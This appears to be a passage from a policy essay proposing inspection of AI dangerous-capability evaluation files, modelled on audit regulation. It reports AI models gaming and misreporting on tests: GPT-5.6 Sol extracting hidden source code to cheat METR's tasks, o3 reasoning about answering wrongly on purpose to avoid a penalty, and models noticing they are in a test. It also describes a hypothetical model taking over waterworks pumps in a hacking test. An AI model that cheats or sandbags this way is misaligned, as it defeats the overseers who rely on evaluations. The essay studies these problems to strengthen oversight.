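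A scanning program was missing, and 36 logs contain the message "command not found". In some benchmarks, tool errors account for more than half of failed tasks, according to Kirgis and colleagues. These runs are some evidence of weakness, because a very capable model might have written its own scanner, but the evaluator should not have counted them the same way as the 30 full attempts.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking test in which scores were unexpectedly low. Some models had declined steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway, and a search for words such as "sorry" found only some of the refusals. Refusals would count as evidence if the waterworks report were about how the model behaves for ordinary users. They are weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

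The evaluator dropped ten runs and gave "unstable environment" as the only explanation. The model took over the pumps in two of them. In its reply, the evaluator says that a firewall had crashed. Network records confirm this for nine runs, including one of the two takeovers. The records for the other takeover are missing, so nobody can tell whether the model got past a working firewall. Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs before analysing their logs, which is reasonable for researchers, but an inspector should start with the unfiltered set.

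**Signs that the model knew it was in a test.** In 11 of the 30 full attempts, the model's written reasoning mentions that the waterworks looks like a simulation, but the model carries on normally each time. In its guidance, the network asks evaluators to report such remarks and warns that a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The inspector would also look for clues in the set-up that could reveal the test. Dubois and colleagues describe how error messages in the AgentHarm benchmark showed the model a folder named "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later. Kirgis and colleagues quote OpenAI's o3 model reasoning that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. Similar reasoning in this file would turn a minor finding into a key one.

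| Gap in the file | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool failures counted as inability | Key | They make up 36 of the 90 reported failures |
| Refusals counted as inability | Key | The report makes a claim about ability |
| Smaller token allowance, with no explanation | Key | A larger one might have changed the result |
| Elicitation stopped while results were improving | Key | The model's limit was not in sight |
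| One success dropped without evidence of a fault | Key | It may disprove the conclusion |
| Nine other runs dropped with a poor explanation | Other | Network records support the decision |
| Remarks about a simulation left out of the report | Other | The model kept trying |

The inspector finds the file materially deficient and its conclusion "not established". The unexplained success might have had an innocent cause, so the inspector cannot call the conclusion wrong.

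The evaluator could correct the report without new tests by claiming only that the model failed 30 full attempts with two million tokens each, and by disclosing the unexplained success. To learn more, someone would have to install the scanner, restore the full allowance and rerun the test. If the model succeeded three times in 40 new runs, the conclusion would be wrong. If it failed all 40, the conclusion may have been right, but the original file would still be deficient.

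### A score that depends on how the evaluator treats cheating

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much can depend on one judgement. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It uses more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

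GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
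| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test. METR published all three and considered none of them robust. It still judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

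The file should let an inspector see how much the choice of estimate mattered, even if they could not say which estimate was right. It would need to include the rule on cheating and its date, the runs that METR flagged, the method for detecting them, and the result under each way of treating them. The inspector would also read some unflagged runs, in case the method had missed any cheating. The file should include OpenAI's scores too, because METR's final judgement rested partly on them.

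An evaluator who reported only 11.3 hours would have followed its usual method but hidden the most important uncertainty. That omission should be a key finding. The best way to treat a stolen answer also depends on the question. It is weak evidence about whether a model can finish a long software project honestly, but it is some evidence that the model can get around security.

METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions or tone, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An inspector who could read an evaluator's drafts and e-mails could check whether such a review had affected the evaluator's conclusions.

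### Secrets, hazards and withdrawn models

Agreements like METR's could prevent an evaluator from showing its file to anyone, so inspectors would need a legal right to read it. Otherwise, developers could use these agreements to decide which evaluators faced inspection.

To protect developers' secrets, Kalkar and colleagues suggest security checks on evaluators, secure rooms and limits on copying, with an arbitrator to settle disputes over access. Inspectors could work under the same conditions, as long as, unlike auditors in Illinois, they had a right to take notes and could store them in the secure room.

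Inspectors should divide the work when the files contain hazardous content. An inspector can count runs, compare settings and search for tool errors without reading the model's proposed method for making a toxin. A specialist with security clearance could read that method and judge whether the model's answer was wrong or the grader had misread it.

Withdrawn models are a harder problem because inspectors cannot retest them. A law could require developers to keep each evaluated version available to inspectors for, say, two years after withdrawal. Before a retest, inspectors would have to repeat a few of the original tasks, because the network warns in its guidance that the same model can perform differently depending on who runs it and how. They would also have to work much faster than the PCAOB, or most users might have moved to a newer model by the time the report came out.

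### Keeping evaluators from writing for the inspector

Inspection works best when files are hard to fake. AI logs would be hard to fake because an evaluator would have to invent, for example, 100 consistent transcripts that match the developer's server records. The memo explaining why the evaluator stopped testing is as easy to fake as any auditor's memo, so inspectors should base the grade mainly on the logs.

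Evaluators could still make weak work look thorough, for example by running 1,000 attempts with slightly different wording. This would fill the file without making the test much harder to fail, and an inspector who only counted attempts would reward it. In the waterworks case, the number of stages completed after each change is more informative because it shows whether the changes helped.

Inspectors could also ask the person who ran the test to repeat one run in front of them, using the settings recorded in the file. This takes little effort and would quickly expose a missing tool or a set-up that never worked. A single run could not confirm the original score, because outputs vary by chance.

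If inspectors punished only false reassurance, AI evaluators could protect themselves, much as banks' auditors seem to have done with loan allowances, by reporting that they "cannot rule out" any danger. Such reports would be nearly useless to a government deciding which models need restrictions. Inspectors should grade alarming and inconclusive reports as strictly as reassuring ones. A well-supported finding of insufficient evidence should still be eligible for the top grade, and Kalkar and colleagues regard it as a valid result of an evaluation.

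### The case against inspection

Inspection would take money and the time of scarce experts. If each of the 100 waterworks transcripts ran to 100,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person about four months of full-time work. AI tools can search the logs, but people have to check a sample of what the tools flag and what they don't. The same experts could spend that time testing models, so more inspection could mean fewer evaluations.

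Kirgis and colleagues accept that reading logs properly is expensive, but argue that evaluators often learn more from it than from additional runs. Their best example is a test of AI customer-service agents for an airline. AI tools flagged suspicious tasks, and the researchers then checked all 50 tasks by hand and found errors or ambiguities in 25. Removing those tasks roughly doubled the average score of 13 models, from 20.8% to 40%. An error that large in a test of a dangerous capability could reverse the conclusion. But the researchers studied one public benchmark in detail, and inspectors reviewing 16 or more confidential files a year might be less thorough.

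Inspection could also encourage box-ticking. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluation will shrink to a streamlined checklist, and inspectors could speed this up by rewarding whatever is easiest to check. The FRC now says that high-quality auditing does not come from "retrospective inspection in isolation", so a critic could reasonably ask why the AI field should adopt a method that audit regulators want to rely on less.

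The FRC can shift its attention to firms' quality management systems because two decades of graded files help it judge which systems work, and it still inspects files as direct evidence. An AI inspectorate would start without any graded files. The choice between inspecting systems and inspecting files also matters less for an evaluator with five employees, whose quality management system may be little more than how those five people work.

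Developers or large evaluators might also capture the inspectorate. The biggest evaluators would supply many of its staff and could persuade it to treat their methods as the standard, which would disadvantage newcomers with better ideas. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving people from outside both the AI and auditing industries a significant share of the board's seats, and letting several governments appoint and remove members. This may reduce the risk of capture on the board, but it does little about inspectors who hope to work for an evaluator later.

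Inspection also leaves developers free to choose their evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take risky securities from one credit rating agency to another until they got a top rating. They propose that companies pay into a fund and that a separate administrator assign the evaluators. Without a similar arrangement, an evaluator could run undemanding tests, document them well, and still win plenty of business.

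The most serious objection is that inspection could create false confidence. A good grade would apply to one test of one version of a model, but the public might take it to mean that an official inspector had found the model safe. An accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Even in auditing, Aobdia's data showed that a clean inspection was poor evidence that the accounts were right.

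### Testing whether good files go with right answers

Aobdia could check inspectors' grades against restatements of companies' accounts. AI evaluators' mistakes may never come to light, so an inspectorate that only read files might have no such check on its grades. It would need to rerun some of the tests, which is known as re-performance.

The inspectorate would have to retest models from both well-graded and badly graded files, chosen at random. If it retested only after a bad grade, it would find mistakes only in bad files and might conclude that good files contained none. The retesters should not know the grade, since they might try harder to prove a bad file wrong. To keep the comparison fair, they should begin with tools available when the model was first tested.

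A success in the retest shows that "cannot" was wrong, but another failure does not prove it right, since both teams may have missed the same ability. Comparing how often retests overturn conclusions in well-graded and badly graded files could still be informative. If retests overturned 5% of the reassuring conclusions in well-graded files and 25% in badly graded ones, the inspectorate would need about 50 retests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference as small as the one Aobdia found in auditing, 10% against 15%, it would need nearly 700 from each.

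If a field produced 20 files a year and a fifth of them received poor grades, collecting 50 poor files would take more than 12 years. Blind tests could produce evidence sooner. The inspectorate could give several evaluators a model that another team had already induced to perform a hazardous task, without telling the evaluators about that result. It would grade their files before checking which of them had found the ability. If the evaluators with the best files missed it as often as the rest, the inspectors would need to change what they look for in a file.
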